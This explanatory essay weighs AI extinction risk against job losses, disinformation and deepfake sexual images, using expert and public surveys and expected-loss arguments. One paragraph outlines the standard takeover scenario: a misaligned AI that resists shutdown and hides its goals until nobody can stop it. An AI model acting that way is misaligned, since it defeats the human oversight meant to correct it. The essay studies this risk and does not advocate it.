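# Why some people rank AI-enabled disinformation and intimate-image abuse below existential risk and economic upheaval

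## What is being ranked, and in what sense?

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) rank human extinction first, with mass economic disruption not far behind. They rank disinformation and fake sexual images of real people lower, although people already commit both harms with AI. Others reverse the order or think that ranking these concerns is a mistake. Much of the dispute is about facts and moral values, but some of it arises because people use "doom" for different outcomes and "more important" for different comparisons.

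### The four concerns

Disinformation is false content spread knowingly. Misinformation is a broader term that also covers honest mistakes. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. A political consultant had commissioned the call. Fake calls can also harm people who never hear one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report on the risks of advanced AI, counts among the harms the extra effort that the public must make to tell reliable information from falsehood.

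Intimate-image abuse here means creating or sharing AI-generated sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. Sexual images of children are a separate and graver crime. In the same month as the Biden call, users of the social network X shared AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post drew more than 45 million views before X took it down. Unlike a fake recording of a politician, which works by fooling people, a fake nude can humiliate its subject even when viewers know it is fake.

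Economic upheaval means large and fast losses of jobs, wages or bargaining power because of AI. South Korea offers a possible early case. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites Bank of Korea research which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Of those lost jobs, 268,000 (94%) were in industries with high exposure to AI (roughly, those where AI could do much of the work). AI may not have caused the losses, since South Korea's young population was shrinking anyway and exposed industries can cut junior staff for other reasons. The losses are also far smaller than the upheaval that the most worried people have in mind.

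The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm has to be permanent. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible, but it would count as "endurable" in his scheme because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that such an event could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups.

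No AI catastrophe on that scale has happened, so any concrete example has to be hypothetical. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) outlines the standard scenario in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Engineers build a machine that is vastly better than humans at gaining power, and its goal turns out to differ from what people want. The stock example is making as many paperclips as possible. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources. A capable enough machine would therefore resist shutdown, and might hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

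### P(doom)

People usually call their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their p(doom). The term began as shorthand in comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The earliest known use was in 2009, by a sceptic who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). The term spread to the press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers began to warn in public. Estimates range from effectively zero to 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

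The numbers often aren't comparable, even when they look it, partly because they can refer to different outcomes. *Disambiguating Doom*, a forum post, lists several events that could count as doom, including the deaths of billions of people, the extinction of humanity, and the loss of most of the future's potential value. Any of these can happen without at least one of the others. For example, billions could die and the survivors rebuild, or everyone could live on, even comfortably, under machines that never again let humans decide anything important. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds civilisational collapse to the usual meanings.

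Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, showed in 2023 how much this matters within a single head. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. For most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI he gave 20%, and for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that period, 46%. A reporter could truthfully print either of the last two as his p(doom). (Christiano also warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit.)

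People who give a probability of death by AI may also have different time spans or conditions in mind. Isaac King points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that one speaker may mean death within five to ten years, another within 80 to 200, and a third the chance of death once superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if built. That person can honestly answer 50% if the question assumes superintelligence is built, or 15% (0.3 × 0.5) if it doesn't.

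People who mean different things can give the same answer to even a carefully worded question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording of an item from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. A respondent who puts extinction at 5% and disempowerment alone near zero would answer 5%, and so would one who puts extinction at 1% and disempowerment alone at 4%, though the two might want quite different things done.

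Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI extinction, dislikes the term for a related reason. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint that people with the same number "may have wildly different models" and mostly use the number as a badge, like a star sign. He would rather ask which policy a person thinks would be enough to prevent extinction. The forum member who posted his complaint agrees in part but defends giving a range, because words like "probably" are even vaguer. That seems right for coarse comparisons, since two people who answer 90% and 0.1% disagree however they define the term. If they answer 10% and 20%, they may only be defining it differently.

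### Four things that "ranking" can mean

Suppose everyone agreed on the definitions. "Extinction ranks above intimate-image abuse" would still be ambiguous between at least four claims.

The ranking may be a claim about which harm is worst in total. For harms that might not happen, people who rank this way usually compare expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Or the ranking may be a claim about marginal priority, meaning where one more hour or dollar would do the most good given what others already do. These rankings can differ, because the largest problem is a poor place for the next dollar if it already gets plenty of money or if nobody knows what to spend it on.

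Urgency is a separate measure, of which harms cannot wait. Present harms are urgent because each week of delay brings new victims, but a future catastrophe is also urgent if the chance to prevent it will close soon. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, distinguished seriousness from urgency in a remark that Häggström quotes. Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but also said that those two "need to be confronted urgently".

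The last claim is about which harm a particular person, company or government has a duty to stop. The answer depends on who caused the harm and who can end it, so it differs from one actor to the next.

A person can rank the same harm low in total severity and high in urgency without contradicting herself. An engineer at a company that makes a photo-editing app might think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and rank intimate-image abuse near the bottom of AI harms by total damage. Then a woman she doesn't know writes to say that one of her colleagues has used the app to turn her holiday photo into a nude. The engineer can switch off the feature within hours, and nothing she believes about extinction gives her a reason to leave it on. She may well put this before all her other work, because her own product did the damage.

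A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would object that the engineer's duty is just to do whatever does the most good, and that her connection to the app matters only because it makes the fix cheap. Many people think this leaves out part of what she owes the woman in the photograph. The two views recommend the same thing in this example, but they differ when stopping the abuse is expensive and the money could go to preventing something larger.

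A listener who takes the ranking as a claim about duty will hear "I rank image abuse low" as "I wouldn't bother to stop it" and take offence. The speaker may have meant only that image abuse harms fewer people than a catastrophe would kill.

### Safety and ethics

The people who study these harms mostly belong to one of two research traditions. Häggström describes AI safety as focusing on what happens once AI is capable enough to compete with humanity for control, and therefore on existential risk. AI ethics deals with the effects of present technology, such as biased systems, loss of privacy, and threats to democracy from deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names meant nearly the same thing until 2022, when he went to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the communities "despise each other".

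Dani Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics and found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field. The quarrel between the two fields became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Researchers working on existing harms replied that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing.

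In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the picture of two hostile camps largely a caricature, but they still find real differences between the AI safety and AI ethics traditions. One is a factual belief. People in the safety tradition generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in the ethics tradition consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if possible at all. The other is about values. Safety research tends to be utilitarian and to favour protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

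These differences are independent. Someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still believe that people being harmed now should be helped first, and a thorough utilitarian can think the extinction scenarios are nonsense. The four concerns also don't divide neatly between the traditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has "safety" in its title but covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation and labour markets alongside loss of control. Bristow and colleagues also cite an open letter calling for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes as an example of the two sides working together.

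Journalists and researchers often describe the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, but neither label fits well. Häggström recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the decisive breakthrough in AI about three decades away, and that by 2024 estimates had often dropped to single-digit years. He proposes abandoning the terms. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Even if that estimate is far too high, the risk it describes is not a long-term one. Bristow and colleagues observe that bias and inequality, which are usually called near-term concerns, will be around for the foreseeable future. Fake nudes have no obvious end date either. Bristow and colleagues also object to the tone of the labels, since "near-term" can suggest short-sightedness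 and "long-term" can sound like self-praise.

The labels also conflate when a technology exists with when its effects occur. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) treats these as separate dimensions. Voice-cloning software exists today, but if it left people permanently unwilling to trust any recording, its largest effect would still be decades away.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The best-known expression of the ranking's top half is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Hinton signed, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

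The statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which can kill millions of people. It doesn't mention deepfakes or jobs. A signatory could therefore believe that disinformation or unemployment deserves just as much effort, and one signatory, Erik Brynjolfsson, is an economist known for his research on AI and work. People who cite the statement as proof that experts rank present harms low are inferring a ranking it doesn't contain. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks named misinformation among the immediate risks the world was already grappling with, and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence as well.

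## How do experts and the public rank these harms?

Experts rank AI's harms differently, and the order also depends on how the question is asked. Extinction looks like a major concern when researchers estimate its probability, but few name it as their greatest worry. Disinformation ranks high when people pick harms from a list.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment comes from this survey, which Katja Grace and her colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The same respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. AI that makes it easy to spread false information,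 for example with deepfakes, ranked highest, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

These answers don't conflict. Someone who thinks a flood of deepfakes is almost certain and extinction has a 5% chance may well feel more concerned about deepfakes. She would probably still rank extinction first by expected loss, since a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected 400 million deaths. A scale of concern that stops at "extreme" also doesn't let her show that one extreme concern is a thousand times larger than another.

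O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that doing so treats researchers as privileged forecasters and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The objection is partly fair, because training neural networks doesn't give people practice at estimating the odds of extinction. But anyone who ranks harms by expected loss still needs probability estimates.

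### The one thing that worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI, and kept 4,260 completed surveys for analysis. To get answers in researchers' own words, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into about fifty categories.

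Malicious use of AI was the most common worry, but only 10.6% named it. Inappropriate use more generally (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%) followed. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype about AI (5.1%) or bias (4.5%). O'Donovan and colleagues use this finding to challenge what they see as the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers.

The 3% figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control), for advanced AI, and for disempowerment. One respondent worried about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The team put that answer under disempowerment, although permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Adding these categories to existential risk triples the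 total. The other concerns grow too when their neighbouring categories join them:

| Broad worry | Categories added together | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| False or manipulative content | Misinformation 8.8%, manipulation 1.9%, low-quality AI content 1.1%, content that people can't tell from human work 0.7% | 12.5% |
| Jobs and inequality | Jobs 7.1%, inequality 3.8% | 10.9% |
| Loss of control over AI | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, advanced AI 2.0%, disempowerment 1.0% | 10.4% |

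The true shares are probably lower. The team could put one answer in up to three categories, so these sums may count some people twice. A person who worries about alignment may also have something milder than catastrophe in mind, such as a bank whose software makes lending decisions that nobody intended. The totals are close enough that someone else sorting the same answers could reverse their order. Malicious use, the largest category, could be split among several concerns, because a respondent who fears "bad actors" might mean fake videos or engineered viruses.

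Even on the broadest definition of losing control of AI, about nine in ten of these researchers named something else. People who say the field as a whole puts extinction first are wrong about what is on most researchers' minds, or at least about what was in mid-2024.

The other nine in ten don't necessarily think extinction unimportant, since a researcher who ranks it as their second-greatest worry can look the same in the results as one who considers it science fiction. Not everyone who expects very powerful AI puts extinction first, either. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the other respondents. Expecting AGI seems to matter, but something else must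 explain why so few of those who expect it put catastrophe first.

The survey also has ordinary limitations. Only 7.6% of the people invited started it, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Nobody knows which way the low response rate biases the results, since researchers tired of hype may be as keen to reply as frightened ones. The survey was only in English and closed in July 2024, before the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026. Those advances could equally have raised the share who fear losing control or the share who fear for their jobs.

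### What specialists in AI risk think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned a different group, 272 experts from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant role or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. People who choose such work are likely to be more worried about AI than AI researchers in general, and some of the experts volunteered through a public form.

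The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if nobody took extra measures. The average of these levels is the risk's severity score.

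The five highest scores were almost equal:

| Risk | Severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The 0.05 gap between the top and bottom of the table means very little, particularly because different people rated different risks. While 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, only 71 rated false information.

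The categories also don't match the four concerns compared here, and none covers extinction alone. Competitive dynamics means a race between companies or countries to build AI quickly, which is more a cause of harm than a harm in itself. Dangerous capabilities include weapons design, AI systems that copy themselves, and persuasion, so a propaganda campaign and an AI takeover could both count towards that score.

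Saeri and colleagues defined false information as AI systems *inadvertently* producing or spreading falsehoods, as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. Deliberate campaigns belonged to a separate category, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which did not reach the top five. In their published comments on false information, however, some experts discuss scammers and governments that stay in power by lying. The result therefore supports the view that AI-made falsehood in general is a serious risk, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate disinformation.

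### A million deaths or $100 billion

Experts in the study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The word "catastrophic" covered a very wide range of outcomes, so these figures are not estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, destroyed democracy around the world or caused a "global breakdown of truth and trust". MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a risk could get the top rating for financial losses alone. Taken literally, the thresholds for deaths and money equate one death with $100,000 in losses. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and say some imprecision was unavoidable with so many kinds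 of harm on one scale.

One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion in lost pay would count as catastrophic, even if AI made the world richer and nearly everyone better off. Human extinction would get the same rating, though it would kill about 8,000 times the million people needed for that rating and prevent every later generation from existing. People who put extinction first do so largely because of that difference, which the scale cannot measure.

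Estimates are much lower when catastrophe is defined more strictly. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined it as at least 800 million deaths, where estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The stricter definition explains some of the gap. Differences in who answered probably explain some of it too, since specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with accurate records do.

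The way the study averages severity also favours likely harms over huge ones, because each step up the scale adds one point to the score but multiplies the money lost many times over. Suppose online scams are certain to cost $1 billion, while a rogue AI has a 20% chance of costing $10 trillion and otherwise costs nothing. The scams are certain to be "severe", so they score 4. The rogue AI scores 1.8, because it has an 80% chance of being "negligible" (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8). Yet its expected loss is $2 trillion, 2,000 times the loss from the scams.

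The actual results were similar. The experts gave AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information, but they rated false information as more severe on average. An expert's ranking of the two would therefore depend on whether they used the average score, to judge the damage in a typical future, or the chance of catastrophe, to judge the worst futures.

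Saeri and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell for every risk, but it stayed above 10% for five, including inequality and unemployment at 11%. False information dropped below 10%. This gives modest support for ranking economic upheaval above disinformation, since the experts thought it more likely to cause a catastrophe even with precautions. But the gap is small, and $100 billion in lost wages is much easier to reach than a worldwide collapse of trust.

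### The same experts, a different order

Saeri and colleagues let every expert choose, from all 24 risks, the three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks led, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality tied at 21.6%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

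Deliberate disinformation ranked third for concern, though it had missed the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI rose even further, from 20th for severity to 8th for concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more vivid to people outside the relevant field, or that experts care about things the severity scale leaves out. Both seem plausible. The severity ratings did not include, for example, the opinion of a cyberattack expert on the fake political videos they see every day.

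The ranking also depends on how the list divides up the risks, so merging or splitting categories would change the order even if the experts' views stayed the same. An expert worried about AI-made falsehood could use her three choices on false information, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. Someone worried about an AI takeover had to choose among dangerous capabilities, AI with its own goals, the loss of human agency and other categories.

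In a separate rating of responsibility, the experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks, and they usually said the same of governments and regulators. The study did not cover how easy each risk would be to reduce, so its results don't show where an extra dollar would do the most good.

### Where sexual images appear

None of these surveys asked separately about intimate-image abuse, so they provide almost no evidence about how people rank it. No category in O'Donovan and colleagues' table of worries mentions sexual images. A respondent most worried about fake nudes would probably have been counted under malicious use or misuse, or perhaps under privacy, where that worry can't be separated from others.

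In the Delphi study, "humiliating or sexual imagery" is the last example in the definition of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", after plagiarism and financial impersonation. Sexual images of children fall under a different category, exposure to toxic content. Neither category made the top five for severity or for concern.

Expert scores for fraud and toxic content don't show that experts rank image abuse low, because a score for either category would mostly reflect other harms. The published comments on the fraud category are about scams, manipulation and who should prevent them, and none mentions sexual images. One expert thought that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which over five years would reach the threshold for catastrophe even with image abuse left out. An expert who did raise pornographic images based on real people did so under toxic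 content.

The severity scale is also poorly suited to this abuse. It covers ten kinds of harm, including property damage and financial loss, but has no column for psychological harm. The nearest description is probably "targeted harassment" affecting thousands of people, which counts as "substantial", the middle level. If the abuse drove some victims to suicide, the physical harm would also rate as "substantial", which covers 1 to 99 deaths. An expert could rate the abuse "severe" by treating each fake nude as a privacy breach and counting more than a million victims. All these ratings depend on the number of people harmed, and hardly at all on how badly each person suffers.

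The gender mix of respondents may also matter. Women made up 18% of the University College London sample and 26% of the Delphi panel. In the London survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% versus 4%) and felt more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. If women also worry more about sexual deepfakes, these samples would understate the concern even in response to a direct question about it.

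### The public

Members of the public and AI researchers choose much the same harms when they see the same list. In 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people in the UK how AI could negatively affect people's lives, and O'Donovan and colleagues later asked AI researchers the same question. The top three answers in both groups were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

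Respondents asked about "people's lives" tend to think of things that could happen to them in everyday life, which helps explain why customer service ranked fourth. The question is a reasonable way to find out which harms people expect to meet, but it can't show that they would accept a higher risk of extinction in return for less disinformation. The comparison is also rough because the researchers came from around the world, although O'Donovan and colleagues checked those working in Britain and found no substantial differences.

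The public and the researchers disagree far more about AI's benefits, and whether they outweigh the risks, than about which harms come first. In the British survey, 36% of the public saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The survey also found that 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers.

Experts and the public disagree more about job losses than about false information. For its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, put similar questions to American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. For job losses, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were that concerned.

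## Why does extinction come first even if it is unlikely?

Most people who put extinction first do so by comparing expected losses. Extinction would take everything from everyone, so even if it is quite unlikely, its expected loss can be larger than that of an abuse that happens every day.

### The calculation for people alive today

Comparing a death with a humiliation requires a common unit. Health economists often use the healthy life-year, one year of life in full health. Losing 0.1 healthy life-years is equivalent to dying about five weeks early.

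The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a campaign prevents 100,000 cases of intimate-image abuse, each of which would have taken 0.1 healthy life-years from the victim. The campaign saves 10,000 life-years. If everyone on Earth died tomorrow, about 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left would lose 320 billion life-years. Dividing 10,000 by 320 billion gives roughly 3 in 100 million. A project that lowered the probability of extinction by that amount would therefore save as many life-years, on average, as the campaign.

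The 0.1 is a guess, and for some victims it is surely too low. If each case instead took away a full year of healthy life, and the campaign prevented ten million cases, it would save 10 million life-years. A project on extinction would have to cut the risk by 3 in 100,000 to match that. This is a thousand times the cut needed before, but still a small change in the risk.

The same method works for comparing totals. AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. A 5% chance of losing 320 billion life-years is an expected loss of 16 billion. At 0.1 life-years per case, that equals 160 billion cases of abuse, or 20 for every person alive. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the equivalent is 3.2 billion cases. If it is one in a million, the equivalent is 3.2 million cases, and image abuse could well be the bigger problem. So the ranking doesn't depend much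 on the probability unless it is very small.

The figure of 40 years is a high estimate because it applies only if extinction comes soon. By 2090, most people now alive will have died of other causes. The calculation also adds up different people's losses, which some philosophers reject.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does a similar calculation in dollars. US agencies generally value a life at $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $86,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). If the danger is spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also built a fuller model that gives no weight to future generations. In most of the scenarios he tried, it justified spending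 at least 1% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The economist Judith Chevalier finds Jones's main conclusion hard to dispute, but notes in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that he doesn't say who would do the spending. This matters because a country that pays for protection against extinction bears the whole cost and gets only its own citizens' share of the benefit, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay.

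### Adding people who don't exist yet

The calculation so far includes only people now alive. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Its supporters think extinction would also be bad because it would prevent those lives.

There could be a great many of them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill supposes that humanity keeps its present population and lasts as long as a typical mammal species. About 80 trillion people would then be still to come, 10,000 for each person alive today. Bostrom, in a 2013 paper, assumes a population of only one billion but lets it last for the billion years or so that Earth may stay habitable. That makes 10 quadrillion lives. If each lasts 80 years, the figures grow like this:

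| People counted | Life-years lost in extinction | Cut in risk that saves 10,000 life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Alive now | 320 billion | 1 in 32 million |
| MacAskill's 80 trillion | 6.4 quadrillion | 1 in 640 billion |
| Bostrom's 10 quadrillion | 800 quadrillion | 1 in 80 trillion |

These totals depend on the assumption that people who survive this century's dangers will have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with pessimism about risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six in every later century, humanity could expect to last only about five centuries after this one. At roughly 10 billion births a century, that means 50 billion future people, 1,600 times fewer than MacAskill's figure.

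Ord expects the risk to fall a long way if humanity gets through the present period. If it fell to one in 10,000 per century, the expected future would be about a million years, and the enormous totals would return. So the longtermist calculation depends not only on a moral view but also on the claim that this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be very safe.

Some people who want governments to do more about catastrophes would rather not base their case on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if trillions of future lives are at stake, even a minute cut in the risk would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They say a democratic government can't adopt a policy on that basis, and they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports a large effort.

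### Reasons to leave future people out

One reason comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If a person is never conceived, nobody is deprived of anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and the second and third rows of the table add nothing.

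The view has awkward results in other cases. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and the waste poisons a town in 300 years. The decision also changes who meets whom over those centuries, so the people poisoned would never have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are still worth living, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people still think the government did something wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it has led many of them to give future people some weight without treating a life that never begins as equivalent to a death.

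Discounting is another way to give the future less weight. At 1% a year, a life-year 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of one today. With a steady population of 8 billion, the whole future then adds up to about 800 billion life-years, however long humanity lasts, which is only two and a half times the 320 billion in the first row.

Economists have a good reason to discount future money, because people will probably be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. That reason doesn't apply to deaths, and discounting them simply because they come later is much harder to defend. It would mean that a murder in 2526 was less than 1% as bad as a murder today.

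The future may also turn out not to be good. It could contain permanent dictatorship, or far more suffering than factory farming causes now. If someone gives a 60% chance to a good future and a 40% chance to an equally bad one, the expected value is a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. A fifth of several quadrillion life-years is still enormous, so the argument fails only for people who expect the bad to equal or outweigh the good. Those people have more reason to improve the future than to extend it.

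Someone who fully accepts any of these objections goes back to roughly the first row of the table, except for the person who expects the future to be bad. The ranking can still hold in that row, but someone there can no longer say that extinction would matter most even if its chance were one in a billion.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Extinction is also permanent, which gives people a reason to worry about it that doesn't depend on counting life-years. Societies usually learn to control a technology by getting it wrong first. Regulators tightened the testing of new medicines after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects around 1960. A government that passes a bad law on disinformation can repeal it when it fails. Nobody can learn from extinction, so any protection has to work the first time, and people have to put it in place before they have proof that they need it.

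The philosopher Derek Parfit tried to separate the permanence of extinction from the number of deaths. He compared peace with a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, where the gap in deaths is far larger. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the 1% who survived the first could rebuild civilisation. Ord adds that earlier generations built up knowledge and institutions in the hope that later ones would carry them on, and the generation that let humanity die out would end all of it.

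Intimate-image abuse can also do permanent harm. A teenager may kill herself after classmates share a fake nude of her, and nobody can delete the image from every phone that has stored it. But her family and school can still act to protect other girls, whereas extinction would leave nobody to protect or to act.

The argument can also count against extreme caution. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might deprive people of cures and wealth forever, and Bostrom includes permanent stagnation among the existential risks. A temporary pause is less open to this objection because governments could lift it.

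### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes can lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet. He says he has magical powers and will save 100 quintillion lives in another universe if you hand it over. You give him a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth. The expected benefit is still 100,000 lives, so by this calculation you should hand over the wallet. Lowering your estimate doesn't solve the problem, because he can promise to save more lives.

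Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that a large enough benefit, however unlikely, always outweighs a certain one. If extinction would mean losing 800 quadrillion life-years, almost any plan that might prevent it can outweigh almost any help for a living person. Many people consider this a good reason to distrust the longtermist version of the argument.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. Suppose a woman is certain to save a million lives. Someone offers to multiply the number of lives by a thousand if she gives up a hundredth of her chance of saving them. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,000 such trades, she has about a two in a billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of lives. If it is foolish to end up with that gamble, she must have been wrong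 to accept at least one of the trades, although each looked good when she made it.

A blunter solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy 56-year-old man has roughly that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it.

People who rank extinction first reply that their estimates, such as 5%, are far above Buffon's threshold. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and refusing to board would not be fanatical. This is a good reply to the charge that extinction is too unlikely to deserve attention.

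Even if the risk is 5%, that doesn't fully answer the charge when the question is what one person should do. A researcher or donor might change the risk by only 3 in 100 million, which is far below Buffon's threshold. Their position is more like that of a voter, who will almost never decide a national election but may still have good reason to vote because the result affects so many people's lives. Applying a threshold to each person separately would also rule out useful group efforts. If 10,000 engineers each make a nuclear plant safer by an amount too small to notice, the plant can still end up much safer. It therefore seems more sensible to ask whether the whole programme of work can change the risk by a worthwhile amount.

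### Can anyone show that an action lowers the risk?

Nobody can measure how much a safety programme has reduced the risk of extinction in the way a charity can count the sexual images it has helped victims remove. If a programme cut the risk from 5% to 4% and humanity survived, the world would look just as it would have without the programme. The first calculation was for a project assumed to lower the risk by 3 in 100 million, but finding such a project is difficult.

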